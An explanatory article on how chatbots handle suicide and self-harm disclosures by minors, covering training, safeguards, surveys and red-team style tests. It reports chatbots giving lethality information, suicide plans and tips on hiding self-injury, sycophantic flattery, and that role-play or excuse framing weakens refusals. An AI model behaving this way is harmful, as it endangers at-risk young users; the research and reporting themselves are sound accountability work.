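# Chatbot safeguards for minors: self-harm disclosures, role-play and product liability

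## Chatbots, young users and the safeguards between them

Chatbot safeguards for minors, often called guardrails, are measures AI companies use to limit what a chatbot says to people under 18, or whether they can use it at all. They include the training of the underlying model, filters, age checks and parental controls. They matter most when a young user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They sometimes fail in these conversations, notably when the exchange takes the form of a story or role-play. Families of teenagers who died have sued AI companies in the United States, largely under product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods. Whether the safeguards reduce harm is a separate and harder question.

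### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run the model through an enormous body of writing and adjust it until it predicts well. The resulting model can continue a news report, a recipe, a love scene or a prevention leaflet, but it has no settled role. Developers then give it one by training it further on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, gives the model a single part in these conversations, that of the assistant. The underlying program can produce many other characters.

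This second stage includes refusal training, in which developers teach the model to decline requests that could do harm. They often use reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, said in December 2025 that it decides which answers about suicide and self-harm are better by using people's feedback on how Claude should act and material it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. A newer approach, safe completion, focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse.

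Training gives a model tendencies rather than fixed rules like a list of forbidden words, and those tendencies can fail. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Framing a request as a story, role-play or hypothetical can weaken refusals partly because developers also trained the model to write fiction and stay in character.

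The last component is the system prompt, written instructions that a company places before the conversation, often hidden from the user. It can set the chatbot's tone, give it a character to play or specify how to treat a 15-year-old. A company can change these instructions without retraining the model, so two products built on the same model can behave very differently.

General assistants and companion chatbots can differ greatly. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, is a tool for many tasks, including homework, coding, recipes and letters. A companion chatbot, such as those on Character.AI, acts as a character, friend or partner, with a name, a manner and often a backstory, and users come for the conversation itself. When a general assistant stops helping with algebra to offer a helpline, it interrupts a task, but a companion chatbot that offers one also drops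 the character, which may be the user's whole reason for being there.

The line between general-purpose assistants and companion chatbots is less clear in use. OpenAI forbids its models any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones, even where the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion, which suggests that some users do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) goes further, saying that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Having many uses also creates problems for an assistant. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Claude in 2026 and concluded that a multi-use assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to outside help.

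### What a young person may disclose, and what a good answer does

The CDC, the US public health agency, defines suicidal ideation in its *Definitions* as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) call it passive when a person has thoughts of wanting to die without specific plans or intent to act, and active when the thoughts come with plans or intentions.

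The Indian Health Service's *General Definitions List*, which reproduces CDC wording, describes self-harm without suicidal intent as deliberate behaviour that injures the person or could do so, with no implicit or explicit evidence of suicidal intent. It differs from a suicide attempt in intent, not in the severity of the injury, since an attempt may cause none. *Effects of a Whole-School Prevention Program Targeting Mental Health and Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* (2025), a Swedish school trial, cites a worldwide prevalence of about 18% among adolescents in community samples. Young people often report that they do it to manage emotions or to punish themselves. A chatbot that treats every mention of self-harm as a suicidal emergency will therefore misread many of them, but some are also suicidal, and a chatbot will miss them if it treats self-harm as harmless.

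A disclosure is a user's direct or indirect statement that they are thinking of suicide or self-harm. Many teenagers never make one to anyone they know. Spears and her co-authors used Instagram advertisements to recruit US adolescents aged 13 to 17 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They did not require parental consent, because that requirement screens out teenagers who keep silent. Of the 154 in the final sample, 28% had told no family member or peer. The sample excluded 30 who had told everyone in their lives, and including them lowers the share to about 23%. The teenagers' main reasons for silence were a wish to handle it themselves and fear of a bad reaction. Earlier studies that Spears and her colleagues review found that adolescents also hold back from clinicians because they fear their parents will find out.

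Disclosure rates look different among young people already in care. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, found that 75% of 100 adolescent inpatients had disclosed suicidal ideation. But most young people on a hospital ward have problems that someone has already noticed.

Clinical guidance is fairly settled on how to respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *5 Action Steps to Help Someone Having Thoughts of Suicide* (2024) begins with asking the person directly about suicide. Studies show that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though many people fear that it plants the idea. The remaining steps are to listen without judgment, help keep the person away from the means of harm, connect them with a crisis line and people they trust,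 and stay in touch afterwards. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Talking about suicide risk with patients and families* likewise tells doctors to ask directly and listen to the answer.

988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026), written for counsellors on the US crisis line, treats staying engaged with callers as a way to build an alliance, without which a counsellor can neither assess the danger accurately nor agree a plan with them. #BeThe1To's *How and Why the 5 Steps Can Help*, from a US prevention campaign, advises against ever promising to keep suicidal thoughts secret, a rule relevant to any confidant, including a chatbot.

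### One message through the layers

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT some algebra questions late on a school night, then writes that she is tired of everything and does not see why she should be around next year. This is an indirect self-harm disclosure.

OpenAI sorts a user's account by age before she starts a conversation. She may have given a date of birth, but if it was false, software may still put her in the teen version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include the general topics a user talks about, the times of day she is active, her pattern of use and the age of the account. When the company is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Because the sorting applies to the account rather than the person using it, a girl on her mother's login may well get the adult version.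 The sorting also provides no information about how a user is feeling during a particular conversation.

Anthropic instead requires Claude users to be at least 18, asks them to affirm this at sign-up, and disables accounts once it confirms that they belong to minors. A 15-year-old who doesn't reveal her age is using a product meant for adults, and if she mentions her age while in distress, she may lose her account.

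The system prompt comes next. OpenAI can vary its system-level rules with the user's age, and the user cannot override them. These instructions are written in advance for a whole class of users, so they can include general guidance on distress but nothing about this girl unless the product inserts details from her account.

The model's own answer is the layer that responds most fully to what she wrote, and it arrives in seconds. The model can draw on the algebra, the earlier messages and, if the setting is on, saved memories from other chats. It has no information about her face, her room or whether anyone else in the house is awake. OpenAI acknowledges that the model rarely has the user's full situation or information about what safeguards exist outside the model. In a very long chat, it may not have the whole conversation. ChatGPT drops part of the history, favouring the newest and most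 relevant parts, so something she said weeks earlier could be gone without her knowing.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* gives a model reply to a US user who discloses suicidal thoughts. The reply acknowledges the pain, suggests talking to a trusted person and supplies crisis contacts. OpenAI rejects a bare referral, a cheerful list of reasons to live, and a change of subject. Compared with the clinical guidance, the approved reply does well on warmth and connection, but it asks no questions, not even whether the user has a plan or is safe right now. This is only one example, and it predates the principles for under-18s that OpenAI added in December 2025. Those principles call for extra care with self-harm and with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, and they direct teenagers at imminent risk to emergency services or crisis resources.

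Alongside the main model, a company can run a classifier, a separate model that labels messages, conversations or accounts. On Claude.ai, a small classifier scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Anthropic's protocol extends this detection to users who want to help somebody else and to fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, so the classifier can flag a conversation while the main model is still writing a story. Indirect messages, such as a story a girl writes about herself, are harder to detect than open ones. The classifier cannot distinguish her from a novelist, so Anthropic shows help to both.

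The flag triggers a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a helpline, an emergency service or a trusted person. On Claude.ai, the referral is a banner with contacts from ThroughLine, a firm that maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. OpenAI also uses ThroughLine. A referral is quick and does not require the company to know who the user is, but displaying a banner is not evidence that the user read it or called a helpline.

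According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, when software detects a serious self-harm concern on a teen account linked to a parent's, a small team of trained human reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. The reviewers can weigh tone and context, but a message the software misses does not reach them by this route.

If the reviewers are worried enough, the parent may get an email, text or phone notification. The alert describes the kind of concern and offers resources, but the parent cannot read the chats. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* (2025) reported at the launch that alerts would probably arrive hours after the flag, and that OpenAI might contact the police if it could not reach the parents. Parents can get alerts only if their account is linked to the teenager's. The teenager can undo the link at any time, but the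 parent is notified.

The alert is slow and optional, but unlike the earlier layers, it can involve a parent. Keeping a young person from the means of harm usually takes an adult in the home, and AAP's *Brief interventions that can make a difference in suicide prevention* advises clinicians to talk to parents about doing this. However, some teenagers stay silent because they fear their parents will be told, so alerts may help some young people and lead others to disclose less.

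### Liability and results

When a young user dies, the family's lawyers may rely on several legal ideas. Strict product liability holds a seller responsible for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, rather than in how one copy was made. Failure to warn is the claim that a product was unsafe because the seller did not tell users or parents about a risk it knew or should have known about. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is disputed.

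Companies often reply that their safeguards work, which can mean at least three things: the chatbot gave a safer answer, the user then did something different, or fewer young people were injured or died. Most figures that companies publish are about the chatbot's answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. These figures do not measure changes in what users did, such as calling a helpline, telling a parent or putting distance between themselves and a means of harm.

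Research on human crisis support shows why injuries and deaths need to be counted separately. #BeThe1To cites a study in which callers to the US crisis line felt less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of calls with counsellors who had received a particular training. It cites other studies that found fewer deaths when services kept in contact with high-risk patients after discharge from acute care. The callers' relief is valuable, but it doesn't show whether fewer of them died. A chatbot's test score is even weaker evidence that deaths were prevented, because a company could raise its score to 100% without preventing any if the teenagers in most danger close the banner or take the same conversation to a different app.

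## Surveys of young people who turn to chatbots in distress

Most American teenagers use chatbots, and a minority use them for emotional support. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Courthouse News reported that 64% of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed used chatbots, about three in ten of them daily, mostly to find information, get help with schoolwork or have fun. Parents underestimate this use, as only 51% told Pew that their teenager used a chatbot, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. A parent who doesn't know about an account cannot link it to receive alerts.

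Many children start using chatbots before 13, the minimum age on most popular ones. Nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to Common Sense Media data in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, but that figure probably includes AI built into search engines. In a survey it ran in March 2026, 67% had tried a chatbot at least once, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026).

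Common Sense Media's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* reports that 57% of children had used AI for advice about their health or body, including 42% of those aged 9 to 12. Most (73%) would still take such a question to a trusted adult first. About 12% would go to a chatbot before an adult, rising to 27% among children who use AI every day.

### How many ask for help when distressed

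The most detailed US figures come from two surveys led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, conducted in February and March 2025. The sample came from panels that recruit US households at random, and about half of those contacted responded. Sadness, anger or nerves had led 13.1% of the respondents to ask generative AI for advice or help.

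In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked 1,009 people of the same ages a similar question (*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026), and 19.2% said yes. They describe this as a rise of almost half in a year, but the surveys were about nine months apart, and the new question added feeling stressed to the list of emotions. Regular use doesn't seem to have grown. The share of users who asked for advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so between 8% and 9% of all respondents asked at least monthly in both surveys. The additional users were mostly occasional ones, and the broader question may account for some of them.

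The numbers are lower for minors alone. Before weighting, 23 of the 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 in the November survey (10%) and 83 of the 448 aged 15 to 17 (19%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the weighted figure was 24.1%. The question covered ordinary sadness and anger, so these figures don't measure how many respondents disclosed suicidal thoughts. Records of real conversations are a better guide to how often suicide comes up.

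Other surveys produce much higher figures, largely because their questions are broader. The polling company Gallup asked young people in 16 countries whether they had sought advice from AI, apparently on any subject, and whether they used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The research firm Ipsos BVA asked young Europeans about discussing intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (The Express Tribune, *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*). The Jed Foundation (2026), a US suicide prevention charity for young people, asked school students about using AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. For *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, the charity and Surgo Health, a company focused on access to healthcare, asked a narrower question about using AI for mental health.

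| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 in the US, aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation with Surgo Health | Over 1,300 in the US, aged 13–24, published by March 2026 | Using generative AI for their mental health | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 in the US, aged 12–21, early 2025 | Seeking advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
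| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 in the US, aged 12–21, November 2025 | Asking for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ipsos BVA, in The Express Tribune | 3,800 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, aged 11–25, early 2026 | Discussing intimate or personal matters with a chatbot | Nearly half |
| The Jed Foundation, school survey | Over 5,500 students in 21 US schools and districts, October 2025 to April 2026 | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 3 in 5 |
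| Gallup, in Gault | Over 16,000 in 16 countries, aged 15–22, published November 2026 | Asking AI for advice; using it as a companion | 68%; 33% |

National US surveys that ask specifically about emotional or mental health support report figures between 12% and 19%, which is the better range to use for minors who seek help from a chatbot. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another survey, by the Rithm Project, that found 18% of American teenagers using AI for personal and relational support. The "three in five" figure counts students who use AI when stressed, including those whose distress is much milder and well short of a crisis. It would include a 15-year-old in Texas who told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

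### What users think of the answers

In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of users who asked for advice called it helpful, close to the 92.7% in the earlier survey. Only 25.0% called it "very helpful", while 66.7% chose "somewhat helpful", which can be faint praise. The researchers warn that high ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. A teenager can feel better after an answer that a clinician would consider poor. The surveys also didn't record what the young people had discussed, so ratings of help with exam nerves can't be separated from ratings of help with suicidal thoughts.

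*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported these experiences more often than older ones. The figures are strikingly high, but they depend on what each respondent took encouragement to mean. A clumsy reply in a role-play might count for one teenager and not for another. Checking the figures would require the conversations themselves. They are also compatible with the high helpfulness ratings, since a chatbot can give a user reasonable advice in most conversations and still do serious damage in one.

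### Loneliness, suicidal thoughts and the problem of direction

The Jed Foundation's school survey measured AI use and suicidal thoughts in the same students. Those who used AI for emotional support, problem-solving advice or companionship, or when they felt upset, were lonelier, had poorer mental health and reported a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The foundation released these preliminary findings in July 2026 without saying how large the differences were. All the students attended schools enrolled in the foundation's programmes, and these schools may not resemble American schools in general.

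Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Similarly, Common Sense Media found that younger children who felt lonelier used AI more often for social and emotional support, according to Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help with school* (2026).

All of these results are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person once and compared people with one another. If such a survey found that companion use was twice as common among students who had had suicidal thoughts, it could not show whether those thoughts had led students to the chatbot, the chatbot had made the thoughts worse, or trouble at home had caused both. Gallup's researchers say that their findings cannot establish what causes what for loneliness, and Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, told NPR the same about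 its data on mental health.

There is decent evidence that distress leads to use. The review of adolescent mental health research cites a large longitudinal study which found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, partly through a wish to escape. Some of the association is also nearly automatic, because only students who have been sad can report using AI when sad. That group will tend to have poorer mental health even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. A history of suicidal thoughts may also predate a student's first use of a chatbot.

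Chatbot use could also cause distress, if hours with a companion chatbot replace time with friends or the chatbot agrees with a teenager's bleakest view of herself. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest a loop, in which young people with worse mental health seek out AI and its use may then aggravate their problems. If she is right, evidence that distress came first would not rule out that the chatbot made it worse.

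Family support is an obvious candidate for a third factor. In the survey by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health. Teenagers in that position also have reason to be lonely, even without a phone.

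Third factors can also hide harm. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study in which the teenagers who did not use AI were the most socially isolated and had the lowest socioeconomic status. The largest group used AI often but within limits, and had the strongest social lives. The users may have had more money and more friends to begin with, so a simple comparison with non-users could make chatbots seem to protect against loneliness even if they don't.

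To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same adolescents for months, repeatedly measuring both their chatbot use and their suicidal thoughts. If a teenager's use tends to rise before their distress, that suggests the chatbot is causing harm, while the reverse order suggests that distress is driving use. Comparing each teenager's answers with their earlier ones also removes the influence of fixed circumstances, such as a family's long-term poverty, but not of events that change both measures at once, such as a parent's death or a breakup.

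Random assignment also accounts for those events, because chance spreads them evenly across the groups. Researchers could randomly offer some existing users help to cut down their use, or a version with stronger safeguards, and then compare the groups' distress. They could not ethically give suicidal minors a companion chatbot they suspected of being harmful. Experiments on loneliness have used random assignment, but suicide attempts are so rare that a trial would need a very large sample to detect a change in them.

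### Why some young people prefer a chatbot

In a survey by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 65% of the young people who had used AI for their mental health said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Education Week (2026) gives the sample as 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, and 12% of them had used AI for their mental health, so the 65% amounts to only roughly 105 people, some of them adults.

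Others find a chatbot easier to talk to than a professional. In the European survey that The Express Tribune described, 51% found it easy to discuss their mental health or personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists, but 68% for friends and 61% for parents. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reported a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Feeling understood also plays a part. In Common Sense Media's data, about one in ten children sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

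McBain and colleagues suggest that low cost, speed and a sense of privacy also attract young people, though this is their interpretation of the numbers. Their later survey fits the point about privacy, since 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

Many users have other support, but the survey's figures imply that about 70% of them had not talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months. Respondents who had done so were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot (27.7%, against 19.2% overall). *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* distinguishes between young people who use AI as a tool, as a bridge to other support and as a substitute for care.

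A ban would affect these groups very differently. A girl who uses ChatGPT to work out how to tell her mother something would lose a convenience, and she might tell her mother anyway. A boy who confides only in a companion chatbot would lose the only place where he talks about his distress. He might then turn to a person, which would be better for him if that person responds well, or he might tell nobody, like the silent teenagers in the study by Spears and her colleagues.

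## Scripted tests of how chatbots answer self-harm disclosures

Surveys show how many young people ask chatbots for help but contain very little about the answers they get. To study the answers, researchers usually write the messages themselves, send them to a chatbot and score the replies. Some ask a chatbot a fixed list of questions many times and compare its behaviour with clinicians' judgments of risk. Others pose as a troubled teenager in conversations that last several turns, sometimes more than an hour.

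### Fixed questions and clinicians' ratings

Ryan McBain's group at RAND published the best-known test with fixed questions in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. The team wrote 30 questions about suicide, some on statistics or policy, some on the process of an attempt, and some asking for advice about suicidal thoughts. Thirteen clinicians rated each question from 1 to 5 (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). They rated how likely they thought someone was to use an answer to enable suicide rather than for another purpose (Psychiatric News, 2025, *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*). Each question's average rating put it in one of five bands. A question about which US state has the highest suicide rate fell in the lowest band, and requests for instructions fell in the highest.

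In October 2024, the team sent every question 100 times to each of three models. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* lists them as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two researchers labelled each of the 9,000 answers as direct if it gave specific information in response to the question, or nondirect if it refused, generalised or changed the subject.

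None of the three chatbots gave a direct answer to any very-high-risk question. Below that level, the clinicians' risk ratings were a poor predictor of whether a chatbot would answer. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question, while Gemini answered only 25% of them. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions, slightly more than its 73% of low-risk ones. Claude answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, adds that the odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question were not statistically different from the odds for a very-low-risk one.

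These percentages are less precise than they look. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that only five questions fell in the high-risk band and that Gemini's 20% came from one of them. Gemini evidently answered that question every time and never answered the other four. Repeating a question 100 times measures how consistently a chatbot answers it, but five questions are still not a good sample of what people ask.

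ChatGPT and Claude often gave direct answers about how lethal different suicide methods are. But ChatGPT frequently declined a low-risk request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and when it referred users to a helpline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988.

Anthropic told the Associated Press that it would review the findings (*Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response*, 2025). OpenAI said it was developing tools to detect distress better, and Google did not respond. McBain thought Google might have "gone overboard" with Gemini's restrictions.

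Live Science's journalists soon tried some of the questions on newer versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions that its predecessor had avoided, including one in the very-high-risk band, and offered no sources of support. A version of ChatGPT that required no login answered a very-high-risk question after two high-risk ones, but not when the journalists asked it alone. GPT-5 was more cautious but could still answer a very-high-risk question. These trials were too few to establish a rate, but they show that the perfect refusal record of 2024 did not last. Google replied that it trains its models to recognise signs of suicide risk and noted Gemini's low rate of direct answers in the original test. OpenAI pointed to a blog post in which it admitted lapses in sensitive situations, and Anthropic did not comment.

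Live Science also found that search engines could supply similar information, so a direct answer from a chatbot may add little to what a determined user could already find. However, a chatbot can tailor its answer to personal details the user has just shared, and a score for single questions doesn't measure that.

### The same questions in 2026

In March 2026, a RAND-led team that included McBain put the same 30 questions to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Meta's Llama 4 Scout (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). They sent each question 100 times through each company's consumer website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. A smaller language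 model labelled the 30,000 answers and agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

The table shows the share of direct answers in the two most dangerous bands, averaged from the published results for each question. The 2024 test also used API access, so the API columns are the closest match to it.

| Chatbot | High risk, API, 2024 | High risk, API, 2026 | High risk, website, 2026 | Very high risk, API, 2024 | Very high risk, API, 2026 | Very high risk, website, 2026 |
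| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 78% | 61% | 41% | 0% | Under 1% | 6% |
| Claude | 69% | 95% | 61% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini | 20% | 65% | 85% | 0% | 16% | 14% |
| Grok | Not tested | 99% | 18% | Not tested | 43% | 3% |
| Llama | Not tested | 80% | 38% | Not tested | 17% | Under 1% |

Two of the older failures no longer appear. Gemini now answers nearly all the harmless statistical questions, and ChatGPT supplied online resources for a suicidal person every time. The chatbots still almost never answer blunt requests for instructions, with 3 direct answers in 3,000 attempts across all the chatbots and both routes. The remaining failure concerns lethality. Consumer websites directly answered 48% of high-risk questions, most of which ask about the relative danger of different methods. About a quarter of the websites' direct answers in the top two risk bands included no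 crisis referral.

Claude and Gemini answered more of the high-risk questions through the API than their predecessors did. This doesn't prove that their makers relaxed the safeguards, because people labelled the answers in 2024 and a model labelled them in 2026, and the models differ in size and purpose. But the figures don't support the claim that newer models are consistently safer.

The gap between website and API matters for children who never open ChatGPT. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts, when the game's developer has added no crisis safeguards to the model behind it. They expect results for products with their own system prompts to fall between the website and API figures. Outsiders often can't tell which layer accounts for the difference. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their consumer chatbots,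 but OpenAI and Meta do not.

Results can also vary widely between versions of the same product. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the 30 questions to three successive OpenAI models through the API. GPT-5 answered 34% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental health chatbot called Ash. Ash gave no direct answers to high-risk questions, and the team presents it as better matched to clinicians' views of risk. But it also answered only 27% of low-risk questions and 5% of very-low-risk ones. McBain counted similar behavior by Gemini in 2024 as a fault.

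### Researchers posing as teenagers

A list of questions can't test whether a chatbot detects that a user is 13, or that she has been sounding worse for the past hour. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed and suicidal, one preoccupied with losing weight, and one drawn to alcohol and drugs. They spent up to two hours on each conversation, working through 20 prepared prompts and following up on ChatGPT's own suggestions. When ChatGPT refused, giving a short, innocent-sounding reason for asking often changed its answer. The suicidal girl's account received advice about self-injury within two minutes and a suicide plan after about an hour.

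They then sent all 60 prompts to GPT-4o through the API, 20 times each, and labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful, and nearly half of those also included a suggested follow-up. In a review of this research, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) report that the harmful share for the suicidal girl's prompts was 44%.

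The group wrote its prompts to find failures, so 53% is not an estimate of how often a real teenager would get a harmful answer. The large-scale tests also used the API, which has no registered age, so their figures don't measure how ChatGPT treated a known 13-year-old. The recorded conversations do show this. PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of them and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personal plans. After seeing the findings, OpenAI said it was still refining how ChatGPT identifies and responds to sensitive situations, the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported.

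Stamatis and colleagues also reran these prompts. On self-harm and suicide, they judged 12% of GPT-5's answers harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's, so GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o had. The innocent-sounding reason raised GPT-5.1's share of harmful answers on all three topics but GPT-5.2's on none. That weakness may be fixed in GPT-5.2, although it still gave many harmful answers when the user offered no excuse. All three models nearly always passed a harder script that reframes a self-harm request over several turns.

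Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with less blatant material. Testers posed as teenagers with 13 common mental health conditions, using both single prompts and longer conversations, according to *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support*. The chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide much better than earlier versions had. They did badly at spotting warning signs spread over several messages, a failure the testers called "missed breadcrumbs". They responded by explaining a physical symptom, following a side issue or continuing to give general advice. In some conversations they suggested ways to hide the marks of self-injury, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the assessment, according to Colleges4us'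 *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*.

Zuromski and colleagues describe similar results from other tests. In one test of messages that only implied suicidal intent, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. In another, unsafe content increased as conversations went on. The reviewers regard indirect and gradual disclosure as typical of adolescents. If they are right, chatbots have improved most on explicit disclosures, which suicidal adolescents are less likely to make. But the reviewers also found that none of these evaluations had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, so the share of disclosures that are indirect is unknown.

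### Companion chatbots in the same tests

Those results all concern general assistants. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with companion chatbots. The study tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, 10 general assistants and 15 companions, excluding pornographic products and those built for mental health. One investigator, playing an adolescent, had three conversations with each chatbot, about suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

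| What the paediatricians found | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically appropriate | 83% | 22% |
| Empathetic | 93% | 42% |
| Easy to understand | 97% | 71% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

The percentages for the first three measures count only conversations that earned the top mark on a three-point scale. Ratings were similar across the three scenarios, so the companions' weakness was not limited to suicide. Their low empathy scores are surprising because users go to companions for emotional connection. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes one chatbot's reply to the sexual assault scenario that seemed to blame the victim. In the same article, Brewster cautioned that the researchers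 had not compared chatbots with clinicians, which makes it hard to judge the chatbots' overall quality. Each chatbot also had only one conversation per scenario, so the figures are much better evidence about the two groups than about any single product.

The psychiatrist Andrew Clark found a similar gap in a smaller test of whether chatbots would set limits with teenagers. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, he played three troubled teenagers in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with 10 chatbots. Each teenager asked each chatbot to endorse two bad ideas, such as leaving school or dating an adult teacher. Clark praised the chatbots for their support, pressed them for a clear position and counted only explicit approval. He reports 19 endorsements in 60 requests (32%), although the results for individual chatbots in his tables add up to 20.

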